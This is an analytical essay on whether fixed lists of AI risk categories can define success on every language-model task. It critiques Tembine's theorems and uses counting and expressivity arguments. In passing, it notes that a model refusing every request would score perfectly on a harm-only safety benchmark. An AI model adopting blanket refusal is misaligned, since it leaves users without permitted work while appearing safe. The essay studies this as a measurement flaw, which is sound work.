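# Can a fixed set of formal risk categories cover every task given to a language model?

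## What it would mean for risk categories to cover every task

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. People use the same model to summarise a contract, plan a holiday, debug a program or write a joke for a wedding speech. Each of these is a *task*, meaning a request together with its *correctness criterion*, the written or unwritten rule someone will use to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. The criterion for an arithmetic sum fits on one line, but the criterion for a wedding joke may exist only in the mind of the person who asked, who may not know what it is until they read a joke that fails to meet it.

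Developers, auditors and regulators usually describe the failures of language models with lists of categories, such as false statements, social bias, leaks of private data and help with crimes. Assessors then check outputs against each category. An organised list of this kind is called a *taxonomy*. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents one built for MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops tests for AI systems. It distinguishes a *harm*, which is damage to people, from a *hazard*, which is a source of possible harm. Many of the categories below are hazards in this sense, because they are features of an output that could lead to harm.

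Could any list of risk categories, fixed in advance, express what counts as a correct result in every task a user may set? A theorem about 34 risk categories formalized this question. The answer depends on what "cover" means. The word has at least four meanings, and a list may cover every task in one sense but not in another.

### What the existing lists are for

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. Three concern what a model writes: discriminatory or toxic language, private information, and misinformation. The others are malicious use, the harms that can arise when people talk to a system that seems human, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. The group wanted to structure the discussion of what could go wrong, and called the result "merely a starting point". They left out the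 benefits of language models, any full survey of uses, and risks that depend on specific applications.

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* (2024) is a model that checks text against a list of 14 risk categories. It reads a prompt or another model's response, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the categories that any unsafe text violates. Six categories concern crime, weapons and hacking: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, and abuse of a code interpreter (a tool with which a model can run programs). The other eight are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, self-harm, sexual content, false information about elections, and specialised advice on money, medicine or law. All but the code interpreter category come from the MLCommons taxonomy.

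These lists were meant to name harms, not to define success. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to a category if the harm is widely recognised as illegal or poses a heightened risk to society or individuals. Their criteria did not include whether users get what they asked for.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of the MLCommons test, which is a *benchmark*, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method. The official set holds 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories. A group of language models marks every response as violating or not violating the standard, and the marks are converted to a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. When a response touches on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters, the graders check for advice and for a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". A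 response that gives a wrong dose therefore passes if it includes a disclaimer. This rule is workable for a test of hazards, where graders need to reach the same verdict, but it would not work for judging the quality of medical advice.

Suppose a user asks for a parody of Ernest Hemingway, roughly 150 words long, about a man assembling a bookcase. The user wants to recognise the style within two sentences and laugh at least once. The model returns a tidy paragraph in which a man reads the instructions, finds that a screw is missing and feels frustrated. The paragraph contains no important falsehood, demeans no one and is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Llama Guard 3 would presumably label it safe, even though it is a bad parody and may not be a parody at all.

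A good parody might even do worse on the list than the dull paragraph, because parodists attribute invented words to a real writer and copy the writer's style as closely as they can. Meta's defamation entry covers false statements likely to damage a living person's reputation. Hemingway died in 1961, but if the user had picked a living novelist, a sharp parody could come close to falling under that entry, and perhaps under the one on intellectual property, while the dull paragraph would not come close to either.

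### Fixed and task-dependent categories

A *fixed category* is a test *c*(*x*, *y*) of a request *x* and an output *y*. Somebody writes the test down in advance and applies it in the same form to every task. It gives 1 if the output has a particular failure and 0 if it does not. The result can depend on the request. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, allow a character in a story to urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but would fail a model that urged the user to do so. Their test is still fixed because the same rule about stories applies to every task. A list of *k* fixed categories gives each output a row of *k* zeros and ones, called its *category profile*.

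A *task-dependent category* has a definition that is incomplete until the task supplies some further information. "The output differs from the intended answer" is one, since nobody can apply it without knowing the intended answer. The test then has the form *c*(*x*, *y*, *s*), where *s* is the information the task has to supply. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows for such tests, since its scores may depend on the prompt, the generated response and the correct response. The wording of a request does not always supply *s*. Two users can type the same sentence about Hemingway and the bookcase when one wants an affectionate parody to print on a retirement card and the other wants a savage one. Each might reject the parody that delighted the other. The category "not the parody the user wanted" fits both cases only because it leaves the users to say what they wanted.

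### Four meanings of coverage

A list has *expressive coverage* of a task if someone who sees only an output's category profile can always work out whether the output meets the criterion. The rule for reading the profile may change with the task. For example, a mark for falsehood can make a summary unacceptable but be irrelevant to a short story. Even with this freedom, Llama Guard 3's list fails on the Hemingway request. The dull paragraph and a funny parody of the same length both get 14 zeros, but only one is acceptable, so no rule based on the profile alone can judge both correctly. A more accurate classifier would not help, since all 28 verdicts are already correct.

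*Guarantee coverage* means that low risk in every category implies a low failure rate on the task. Vidgen and colleagues counted only unsafe responses in the first version of their test. They left out "false refusal", the rejection of harmless requests, because they lacked the resources to assess it. A model that refuses every request would therefore get a perfect score on their test but fail every time it was asked to write a parody.

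Joshi and colleagues show what a real guarantee over a list looks like. They run each response through a series of *m* filters, and their algorithm chooses a threshold for each filter so as to solve

minimise E[*L*ₘ₊₁] subject to E[*L*ⱼ] ≤ *β*ⱼ for *j* = 1, …, *m*.

Here *L*ⱼ is the loss tied to constraint *j*, *β*ⱼ is a budget that the provider sets beforehand, E is the average over new requests, and *L*ₘ₊₁ is the loss on what the provider actually wants. In their experiment, they aimed to maximize helpfulness subject to two safety constraints and one uncertainty constraint. They prove that all *m* constraints hold at once. Under stronger assumptions, they also prove that the remaining loss, *L*ₘ₊₁, is close to the smallest value the constraints permit. That value may still be large if the underlying model writes poor parodies.

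Expressive coverage and guarantee coverage can each hold without the other. Imagine a list, written with copyright in mind, that includes the category "imitates the recognisable style of a known writer", and a user whose only standard is that the style be recognisable. The profile then settles every case: the output is acceptable exactly when that category gives a 1. But a model with low risk in the category hardly ever imitates anyone, so it fails this user nearly every time. For the reverse case, imagine the category "a panel of professional humorists would decline to print this as a parody", with a panel so strict that whatever it accepts also pleases the user. A model that rarely falls into the category will rarely fail the user, so the guarantee holds. The criterion still cannot come out of the profile, because the panel turns down some parodies that the user would have enjoyed along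 with many that the user would have hated. (The same category would condemn every correct answer to a question about tax, which gives some idea of what a guarantee on one task can cost on the others.)

A list of risk categories has *frequency coverage* if its categories account for most of the failures that occur under a given pattern of use. Suppose a general assistant handles 10,000 requests and fails on 500, with 490 failures being false statements or unsafe advice and 10 being bad parodies. A list with categories for falsehood and unsafe advice covers 98% of the failures but none of the bad parodies. If the same model were used in a service for comedy writers, the same list could cover almost none of the failures.

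The remaining sense is *predictive coverage*, where scores on the categories or on a benchmark predict success on the task, whether or not they define it. Perhaps models that make fewer false statements also tend to write funnier parodies, because larger models do better at both. Someone choosing a model for comedy could then reasonably use the falsehood scores, though the scores wouldn't help them decide which of two parodies to keep. Finding out whether such correlations exist requires measurement.

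Even if a set of categories can describe what every task requires, a model's average score in each category may not predict how well it performs a task. For example, a user might want exaggeration in either the style or the subject but never in both, and the set might have one category for each kind. Scoring a single output in both categories is enough to tell whether it is acceptable. But two models could have the same average scores, each exaggerating the style in half of its outputs and the subject in half, while one always fails and the other always succeeds. This happens if the first model exaggerates both or neither in each output and the second exaggerates exactly one.

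### Why fix the list in advance

The strongest motive for a fixed list is that people can use it to audit, compare and regulate models before anyone knows what the models will be used for. European law relies on this. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to assess four risks before every release: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Providers must also write down in advance what level of risk they will accept, so that they cannot loosen the standard when a launch is near. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can show compliance with the AI Act, which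 is binding, by following the code. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A regulator could not do any of this if it had to wait for every user to state a correctness criterion.

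Comparison also requires a shared list. Meta points out that developers each train their safety classifiers to their own policy, and that a classifier should do best on test data that match its policy, so scores from different developers are hard to compare. Inconsistent vocabulary also makes comparison hard. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) compared 74 frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* and give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Some categories also hardly depend on how a model is used. Vidgen and colleagues observe that there are almost no uses in which a model should justify violence or provide access to child abuse material, so they regard their test as a minimum standard, which does not have to describe success.

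Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, start from a model's use, which in their view determines which risks are relevant. Invented facts matter a great deal in a summary of search results but perhaps not at all in brainstorming for a story, and a mistake matters less in the summary of a film review than in the summary of a legal contract. They reserve the word "task" for a general method such as document summarisation, and their term "use", meaning the specific problem to solve, is closer to a task in the sense above. The MLCommons groups concede much of this. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a good result for a general assistant does not carry over to therapy or financial advice, and Ghosh and colleagues let those who apply their standard switch off the sexual content category where such content is a wanted feature.

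This view is a weaker objection to a fixed list than it may seem. Piorkowski and colleagues developed a way to select risks from an existing taxonomy, IBM's AI Risk Atlas. They took five of its risks and asked five researchers under what conditions each would be a concern. The researchers produced 14 conditions, which became questions for the people who plan a use, acquire a model and put it into service. Someone planning a parody generator would probably set aside the risk of invented facts and keep the risk of toxic output. That may well be the right selection, but it adds no entries to the list, and the entries that remain still do not distinguish the dull paragraph about the bookcase from a funny one. Expressive coverage already allowed the profile to be read differently for each task.

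The questionnaires also contain open-ended questions, starting with a request to describe the problem to be solved. The answers are the first place in the procedure where anyone could mention Hemingway. They don't trigger any category, but they go to the people who make the final decision about relevance.

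## A theorem about 34 risk categories, and what its proof shows

Hamidou Tembine, a professor of artificial intelligence in Quebec who works mainly on game theory, stated a theorem about this question in *Machine Mirages* (June 2025). The paper defines 34 kinds of failure and assigns each a numerical risk score. Its first claim is that a model with low scores in all 34 categories will rarely fail at any task whose failures those categories can express. Its second is that there is always some task outside the categories, for which low scores don't guarantee a low risk of failure. Both claims are roughly right, but the paper's proofs do little to support them. The first proof assumes most of what it is meant to show. The second relies on an inequality that can be false, though a short argument repairs it.

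### The 34 pathologies

Tembine calls the failures "computational cognitive pathologies". Twenty are faults in what a model generates, such as hallucination and bluffing. The other 14 are faults in how a system classifies or divides up its input, such as accent bias and overfitting (memorising the training examples without learning to handle new ones). Tembine wanted formulas because names borrowed from human psychology suggest a human mind where there is none, and because benchmarks show that a model fails but not why. His examples come from spoken lessons in African languages.

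| Pathology | The formula in words | Tembine's example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The output lies outside the set of real things | A Wolof proverb that no tradition contains |
| Exaggeration | The output is larger than the true answer by a big factor | A herb that "always" cures every fever |
| Semantic drift | Similarity to the intended meaning falls towards zero as the output goes on | The Senufo word for "soil" gradually comes to mean land ownership |
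| Bluffing | The output is fluent but carries almost no information about the input | A fluent Xhosa answer that evades a question about dates |
| Contextual drift | The context moves far from what it was some steps earlier | The system loses track of who is speaking in a Dagbani conversation |

To apply the formulas, someone still has to choose a measure of similarity, fluency or size, and several formulas contain a true or intended answer that only the task can supply. Some pathologies can only be defined across several outputs. "Cognitive stereotypy" means that a model gives the same output to every input, and "bias amplification" compares averages over groups. This is a problem for the theorems below, which treat each output as either showing a pathology or not.

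The list has no entries for crime, weapons or privacy, which take up much of Llama Guard 3's list. It does cover a model that answers every request with the same polite refusal, which would have scored perfectly on the first MLCommons test. The refusal is fluent, unrelated to the input and always the same, so it fits the formulas for both bluffing and stereotypy.

Tembine's later paper, *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence* (2026), uses a single ratio instead of a list. The ratio multiplies how strongly a system reinforces its own internal state by the system's confidence, then divides by how well that state matches the outside world. A value above 1 marks a mirage. The paper's theorems concern whether groups of interacting systems can settle into a mirage, so they neither support nor weaken the 2025 claims about tasks.

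### How the risk of a pathology becomes a number

Let *L* be the loss that one pathology causes when people use the model. Tembine summarises it with an *expectile*, which resembles an average but can weight outcomes above and below it unequally. For a level *τ* between 0 and 1, the expectile *e* is the number *r* that minimises the average of *w*(*L* − *r*)², where the weight *w* is *τ* if *L* is above *r* and 1 − *τ* otherwise. The expectile is the ordinary average when *τ* = 1/2, and large losses pull it upwards when *τ* is higher.

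Setting the derivative to zero gives a balance between the two sides:

*τ* × (average amount by which *L* exceeds *e*) = (1 − *τ*) × (average amount by which *L* falls short of *e*).

Now suppose the pathology either occurs or does not, so that *L* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The excess is 1 − *e* with probability *p*, and the shortfall is *e* with probability 1 − *p*. The balance becomes

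*τp*(1 − *e*) = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *p*)*e*,

and solving for *e* gives

*e* = *τp* / (*τp* + (1 − *τ*)(1 − *p*)).

*Dual Representation of Expectile based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties* (2019) has the same formula, written with *α* for 1 − *τ*. If a model hallucinates in 1% of its outputs and *τ* is 0.9, then *e* = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8.3%. Equivalently, the expectile multiplies the odds of failure by *τ*/(1 − *τ*), which is nine here.

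Tembine chose expectiles so that the risk would reflect rare disasters as well as frequent small faults. They can do this when losses differ in size. Suppose one model causes a loss of 100 in one output per thousand, and another causes a loss of 1 in one output per ten. Both have an average loss of 0.1, but at *τ* = 0.9 their expectiles are about 0.89 and 0.5, so the model with the rare disasters looks worse. But with a yes-or-no loss, the expectile depends only on the failure rate *p* and rises with it, so it ranks models exactly as their failure rates do. The task losses in Theorem 6 are yes-or-no, so they don't account for severity.

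The 2025 paper allows any *τ* between 0 and 1, which is too permissive. At *τ* = 0.1, a failure rate of 10% gives an expectile of about 1.2%. Low levels also make it unsafe to add up risks. *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016) proves that the expectile of a sum of losses never exceeds the sum of their expectiles if and only if *τ* is at least 1/2. *Risk-Aware Information Theory* (Tembine, 2026) gives the same condition, so anyone who applies the 2025 framework to a whole list should probably require *τ* to be at least 1/2 too.

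### Theorem 6 and the tasks it covers

Theorem 6 rests on the assumption that every task *T* has a pathology that "degrades" it. The loss on the task is the expectile of a variable that equals 1 when an output shows this pathology and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, for every target *ε* > 0 there is a tolerance *δ* > 0 such that, if all 34 risks are at most *δ*, the average loss over requests and tasks is at most *ε*.

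Tembine presents this as a foundation for governing models after training, without knowing the tasks in advance or retraining the model for them. The tasks may come from students, health workers or other programs. Elsewhere in the paper, a person sets a threshold for each of the 34 risks and accepts a system for deployment only if it meets them all. The filters of Joshi and colleagues also use a budget for each constraint, but they keep a separate loss for what the provider wants. Tembine's version has only the risks and the cost of computing. If Theorem 6 did all that he hopes, a separate measure of success would be unnecessary.

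The proof begins by assuming that the pathology spoiling task *T* is number *i* on the list. The loss on the task is then the expectile of pathology *i*, which is how the paper defines the risk *Rᵢ*. With the same *τ* on both sides, the two numbers are equal, so *δ* = *ε* is enough. The proof adds a constant to allow for differences, but the result already follows from the assumption. The hard part is establishing whether a real task's failures coincide with an entry on the list, and the theorem assumes that they do.

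A more useful version would cover tasks that can fail in several ways. A leaflet about malaria might cite an invented study, exaggerate the benefit of a drug or mistake the cause of a symptom. Suppose a task fails whenever any of the 34 pathologies occurs. The probability of failure is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the faults are related. If each has a probability of 0.1%, the task fails at most 3.4% of the time. At *τ* = 0.9, the expectile is then at most 0.0306 / (0.0306 + 0.0966), or about 24%. (Adding the 34 separate expectiles gives a weaker bound of about 30%.) To bring the figure down to 5%, each pathology would have to occur in no more than about one output in 5,850. The guarantee therefore still holds for these tasks, but a longer list would require each pathology to be rarer to keep the same bound.

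The risks also depend on which requests they are measured over. For example, a model could face 34 equally common tasks and always show pathology 1 on task 1, pathology 2 on task 2 and so on, with no other faults. Each pathology would have a probability of only 2.9% across all the tasks, yet the model would fail at every task every time. Adding up the 34 probabilities gives the correct overall failure rate here, 100%.

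The sum doesn't help with a task that nobody has tried. A model might invent sources in 0.1% of all its outputs but in half of its outputs on some obscure branch of law, so a new service for lawyers in that branch would fail half the time. Tembine does say that the distribution of each pathology depends on the context, the user and the task. That seems right, but it means somebody has to measure the risks again for each new task, and Theorem 6 was supposed to make that unnecessary.

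### The "only if" in Corollary 1

According to Corollary 1, the bound holds for a new task *if and only if* its loss can be written as the expectile of one of the 34 pathologies. Tembine concludes that tasks with purely stylistic, emotional or entertainment aims fall outside the guarantee. The "if" direction restates Theorem 6. The paper contains no proof of the "only if" direction, which is false.

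A pharmacist might want a short text about a cough syrup and reject it only if it exaggerates the safe dose, not if it exaggerates how pleasant the syrup tastes. No category on the list matches this criterion, not even "contains an exaggeration". But every rejected text contains an exaggeration, so a model that exaggerates in 0.1% of its outputs for this pharmacist fails at most 0.1% of the time. With the panel of strict humorists in the previous section, the guarantee also held although the category could not express what the user wanted. Corollary 1 treats guarantee coverage as if it required a kind of expressive coverage.

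The correct condition is that every unacceptable output has at least one listed fault. A list gives a guarantee that holds for every possible model exactly when it meets this condition. If it does, the failure rate can't exceed the combined rate of the faults. If some unacceptable output has no listed fault, a model that always gives this output has zero risk on that request but fails every time.

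This condition is weaker than Tembine's but still demanding. It requires every unfunny version of the bookcase parody to contain at least one listed fault. The dull paragraph doesn't obviously contain any. It is on the subject, meets part of the request, and contains nothing made up that a reader would take for fact.

### Whether one model can be best on every risk

Theorem 6 is of practical use only if some model can have low risk in all the categories at once. Theorem 1 seems to cast doubt on this, since it states that no pre-trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is best on all 34 risks. In the proof, Tembine asserts trade-offs, for example between fluency and truth or between novelty and consistency, but derives none. Nothing in the proof excludes a model that gives a fault-free output to every request and so scores zero on all 34. Tembine also appeals to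 the No Free Lunch theorem. Wolpert, who proved the original results, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that all algorithms perform equally on average under a uniform distribution over problems, and that he uses this distribution as a tool without claiming that it describes the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories, and every prediction method is entirely right in one, entirely wrong in another and wrong half the time on average. They argue that treating all eight as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In any case, the 34 fixed risks are not the set of all possible problems, and equal average performance over that set does not put any two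 of the risks in conflict.

Other researchers have proved a conflict between hallucination and calibration that is roughly the kind Theorem 1 needs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination for models whose probabilities are well calibrated, even under ideal conditions. *Innovation* (2026) restates this rate as roughly the total probability of the facts missing from the training data, under certain assumptions about how facts are distributed. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Calibration in these proofs also concerns the probabilities that a model assigns to texts, whereas Tembine's "calibration failure" is a gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that was always right and always certain would show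 neither hallucination nor calibration failure in his sense. Still, these papers specify the two quantities, state their assumptions and derive a bound, and a proof of Theorem 1 would have to do the same for at least one pair on the list.

### Theorem 7 and misuse

In Theorem 7, Tembine says that for any model trained to keep the 34 risks low, there is a task whose criteria those risks cannot express and which has two other properties. First, the lowest average loss that any model can reach on the task differs from the lowest value that any model can reach for the worst of the 34 risks. Second, some person or machine can make the trained model violate the task's objective, either by using adversarial prompts or by chaining its outputs together.

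He gives three examples: imitating a known author's tone regardless of fact, writing emotionally evocative entertainment, and framing a message deceptively in order to persuade. The first two are good examples, since two texts can be equally free of the listed faults while only one sounds like Hemingway or moves anyone to tears. Deceptive persuasion is less clear, because the list already includes an expert tone without substance ("simulated authority") and a blend of true and false statements (the "semiotic Frankenstein effect"). Someone who wants exactly these features has a criterion that the list can express but not guarantee, like the user in the previous section who wanted only a recognisable style.

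The part about misuse has a different flaw. In the theorem, an agent can make the model violate the objective of the outside task. But in the proof, the agent gets the model to achieve that objective at other people's expense, for instance by presenting satirical misinformation as truth or by automating clickbait full of exaggerated claims.

Even with this corrected, whether a task lies outside the guarantee has little to do with whether someone can misuse the model. A request for a Hemingway parody lies outside it, though a failed parody is usually just unfunny. A request for instructions for making nerve gas may lie inside it. If the person's only standard is that no step be invented, a low risk of hallucination makes the model more useful to them. None of the 34 pathologies would apply to the answer, although Llama Guard 3's category for indiscriminate weapons would.

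Tembine's clickbait example also involves exaggeration, which is one of the listed faults. A model that rarely exaggerated, even under hostile prompts, would be hard to use to write clickbait, whether or not the clickbait writer's own criterion fits the list. His broader conclusion, that training alone cannot prevent misuse, may well be true. But it needs evidence about how trained models respond to attacks, which a fact about what a list can express does not provide.

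### Repairing the proof

The proof does not establish the remaining part of the theorem, the inequality between the two minima. Tembine argues that if the loss on a task is not a function of the listed faults, the task and the list are "independent optimization objectives", and so their minima differ. But unrelated quantities can have the same minimum. If some model in the class answered every request for a parody with one that was both funny and free of listed faults, both minima would be zero, and the inequality would be false even though the list could not express what makes a parody funny. Even if the inequality held, it would not describe the trained model that the theorem is meant to be about, since each minimum is taken over all the models in the class.

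A simpler argument proves the result that Tembine wanted. Suppose a request has two different outputs, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and neither has any listed fault. If the model always gives *y*₁, it has zero risk in every category on this request, but it fails every time for a user who accepts only *y*₂. If the model chooses at random, it gives at least one of the two outputs no more than half the time, so at least half the time it fails a user who accepts only that one. With 100 fault-free outputs, there is always some criterion that the model fails at least 99% of the time. Reducing the 34 risks can't change this, because they may all be zero already.

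The argument also works for kinds of text, which matters because hardly anyone insists on one exact text. Suppose we sort the fault-free parodies of Hemingway into affectionate ones, savage ones and the rest. In response to the same request, the model must write at least one of the first two kinds no more than half the time. A user who made that request and wanted that kind won't get it at least half the time. The user could have asked for an affectionate parody, but that would be a new request. The model might handle it perfectly, but the argument would then apply to whatever the longer request left open, such as whether the bookcase should collapse at the end.

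The argument works only if a task has at least two fault-free outputs that a user could want to tell apart. "What is seven times eight?" has only one correct answer, apart from the wording, so if falsehood is on the list, users may have nothing left to disagree about. The choice of task also depends on the model, and a different model may fail a different user, so the argument doesn't identify any task that all models fail. A model good enough at guessing what each user meant could do well with most real people. The limit on the list does not depend on the model, however, because *y*₁ and *y*₂ have the same category profile whichever of them the model gives.

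## Why a fixed list leaves some criteria inexpressible

A list of *k* yes-or-no categories allows at most 2ᵏ category profiles, because each new category at most doubles the number. If there are more possible outputs than profiles, some outputs must share a profile. One such pair was enough to repair the proof of Tembine's Theorem 7. Counting the profiles also shows how many criteria a list cannot express and how long it would have to be to express them all.

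### Counting profiles

For a single request, a correctness criterion can be treated as the set of outputs the user would accept. A fixed list can express that criterion if and only if the user never accepts one output and rejects another with the same profile across the list's categories.

To see why, suppose first that some rule turns profiles into verdicts and always agrees with the user. Two outputs with the same profile look identical to anyone applying the rule, so they get the same verdict, and the user must agree. Now suppose instead that the user never separates two outputs with the same profile. Then we can write the rule as a table. For each profile that occurs, pick any output that has it, ask the user about that output and enter the answer. It makes no difference which output we pick, because the user treats them all alike. Profiles that never occur can have any entry. The finished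 table agrees with the user on every output. (Statisticians call a summary of data "sufficient" when it meets a similar condition.)

Suppose a user asks for the Hemingway parody about the bookcase, only six outputs are possible, and the list has two categories.

| Output | False claim about a real person | Insult to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Funny parody | 0 | 0 |
| Dull paragraph | 0 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 0 | 0 |
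| Funny parody with the wrong year for Hemingway's death | 1 | 0 |
| Dull paragraph with the same wrong year | 1 | 0 |
| Funny parody that calls the reader an idiot | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four possible profiles occur among the six outputs. An expressible criterion must either accept all the outputs with a given profile or reject them all, so there are only 2³ = 8 such criteria. A user might accept any of 2⁶ = 64 sets of outputs, so the list cannot express 56 of them. The eight expressible criteria include "no false claims and no insults" but not "funny", because the first two outputs have the same profile and only one of them is funny.

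Expressing all 64 criteria would require six different profiles. Three well-chosen categories could provide them, since three categories allow eight profiles. But this list of two categories would need two more, because adding only one could split the first three outputs into at most two groups.

Real outputs are far more numerous. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, texts of 100 tokens. Tembine's 34 categories allow 2³⁴ profiles, about 17 billion, so the average profile holds more than 10⁴⁵⁹ texts. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ were readable, the average profile would still hold more than 10⁵⁹ readable texts. Grading each category on a ten-point scale would help little, since it would allow 10³⁴ profiles and leave an average of more than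 10⁴³⁵ texts in each.

### A list that is long enough

A finite list can express every criterion if the texts have a maximum length. Number all the texts of up to 100 tokens and write each number in binary. This takes 1,561 digits, because 2¹⁵⁶¹ is slightly more than the number of texts. Then define one category for each digit position, containing the texts whose number has a 1 in that position. Every text gets its own profile, so these categories can express every possible criterion. Texts of up to 1,000 tokens need 15,610 categories. No finite list is enough for texts of unlimited length, but every real model has a limit on how much it can write.

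The 1,561 questions are fixed in advance and the same for every task, but none of them describes a failure. Whether digit 812 is a 1, for example, doesn't matter to any user. The profile only re-encodes the text, so the rule for reading the profile has to capture everything that makes a parody good. With 34 categories, that rule needs at most a table of 17 billion yes-or-no entries, or about two gigabytes. With 1,561 questions, the table would need an entry for every text, so someone would have to judge about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts in advance to fill it in.

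A list of meaningful categories can be complete if its makers know what it is for. In image recognition, a *concept bottleneck model* first predicts attributes of a picture, such as the colour of a bird's breast, and then uses them to predict the species. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, and a list of 112 yes-or-no attributes determines the species perfectly. The paper also shortens the list to 22 attributes to study what happens when a list lacks information that the task needs. The shorter list lacks some of the right attributes, even though it still allows about 4.2 million combinations, far more than 200 species require.

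To fix this, they added 20 variables that the model learns for itself, which recovered accuracy that comparable models had lost. But nobody has assigned these variables a meaning. Like the binary digits, they carry the missing information in a form that a human reader can't interpret.

### Graded scores and weighted sums

Yes-or-no answers discard information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes to this loss the drop in accuracy that concept bottleneck models often show when they have to use yes-or-no concepts instead of probabilities. Graded scores would remove the counting limit if they could be infinitely precise. A single score could then be a number that uniquely identifies the text, and a suitable rule could recover any criterion from it. The limit for graded scores therefore depends on how precise they are and how people may combine them.

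The usual way to combine category scores is to multiply each by a weight, add the results and accept the output if the total exceeds a cut-off. This method fails for the user discussed above, who wants exaggeration in either the style or the subject, but not both. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the cut-off *t*. An output with neither exaggeration must fail, so 0 ≤ *t*. Outputs with just one must pass, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. Then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so an output with both passes too. No choice of weights works, even though the two categories are enough to decide every case. Weighted sums can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no categories, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 for four.

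Adding up scores for the parts of a text has a similar limit. Suppose a user would accept a parody that is affectionate throughout or savage throughout, but not a mixture, and a grader scores each sentence separately and adds the scores. Take one parody of each kind, equal in length and both above the cut-off, and swap their second halves. Together, the two mixtures contain the same sentences as the originals, so their combined score is the same and at least one mixture must also pass.

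Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards, have studied a more general form of this problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a task as a set of acceptable behaviours. They prove that *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current step and not on the earlier history, cannot capture some of these sets. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". Under a Markov reward, if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is switching between them. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several rewards kept separate can characterise any set of deterministic behaviours, apart from degenerate cases, so the problem in these examples comes from combining everything into one total.

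Adding more scores lets weighted sums express more criteria, but how many more depends on precision. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies search engines that describe each document by *d* numbers and rank documents by a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the query. The result also applies with outputs in place of documents and users in place of queries. Suppose each output's scores and each user's weights are scaled to form vectors of length 1. Suppose also that for every set of outputs of a given size, some user's weights give each member a weighted sum at least 2*γ* higher than that of any output outside the set. Then there are at most (1 + 1/*γ*)ᵈ sets of that size.

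The bound comes from comparing volumes. The weights that pick out two different sets must lie at least 2*γ* apart, so balls of radius *γ* around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + *γ*, which limits how many there can be. For *γ* = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, 34 scores can pick out at most about 2.6 × 10³⁵ sets. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁶ ways to choose 17 outputs from 1,000, so 34 scores can't pick out most of these sets.

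The bound is much less severe if tiny differences count. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, point out that 2*s* + 1 numbers are enough to pick out any *s* items, however many items there are, so 33 scores could pick out any 16 of 1,000 outputs. But this construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶, and no human or automatic grader is that precise.

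The two groups also differ on what happens in practice. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the scores directly to fit the test, they needed more than 18 to pick out every pair from 100 documents, although five are enough in principle. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded with far fewer scores by using a different training objective, so part of the apparent limit came from the training method. They also prove that, for a good margin, the number of scores has to grow only in proportion to *s* log(*n*/*s*), where *n* is the number of items and *s* is the number that match. This is encouraging for a search engine that returns ten documents, but less so for a user who would be happy with any funny parody, because *s* is then enormous.

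### Criteria that people want

Nearly all the criteria that a short list misses would interest no one. A typical one accepts about half of all texts, as if each were chosen by a coin toss. Hardly any of these criteria could be put into words, because there are 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷⁰ criteria for texts of 100 tokens but only about 10⁴⁷⁰ descriptions of that length.

The counting argument is therefore weaker than it looks. Eleven categories allow 2²⁰⁴⁸ different rules for reading a profile, or more than 10⁶¹⁶. This exceeds the number of criteria anyone could describe in 100 tokens, so the count does not rule out a list of 11 categories that can express all of those criteria.

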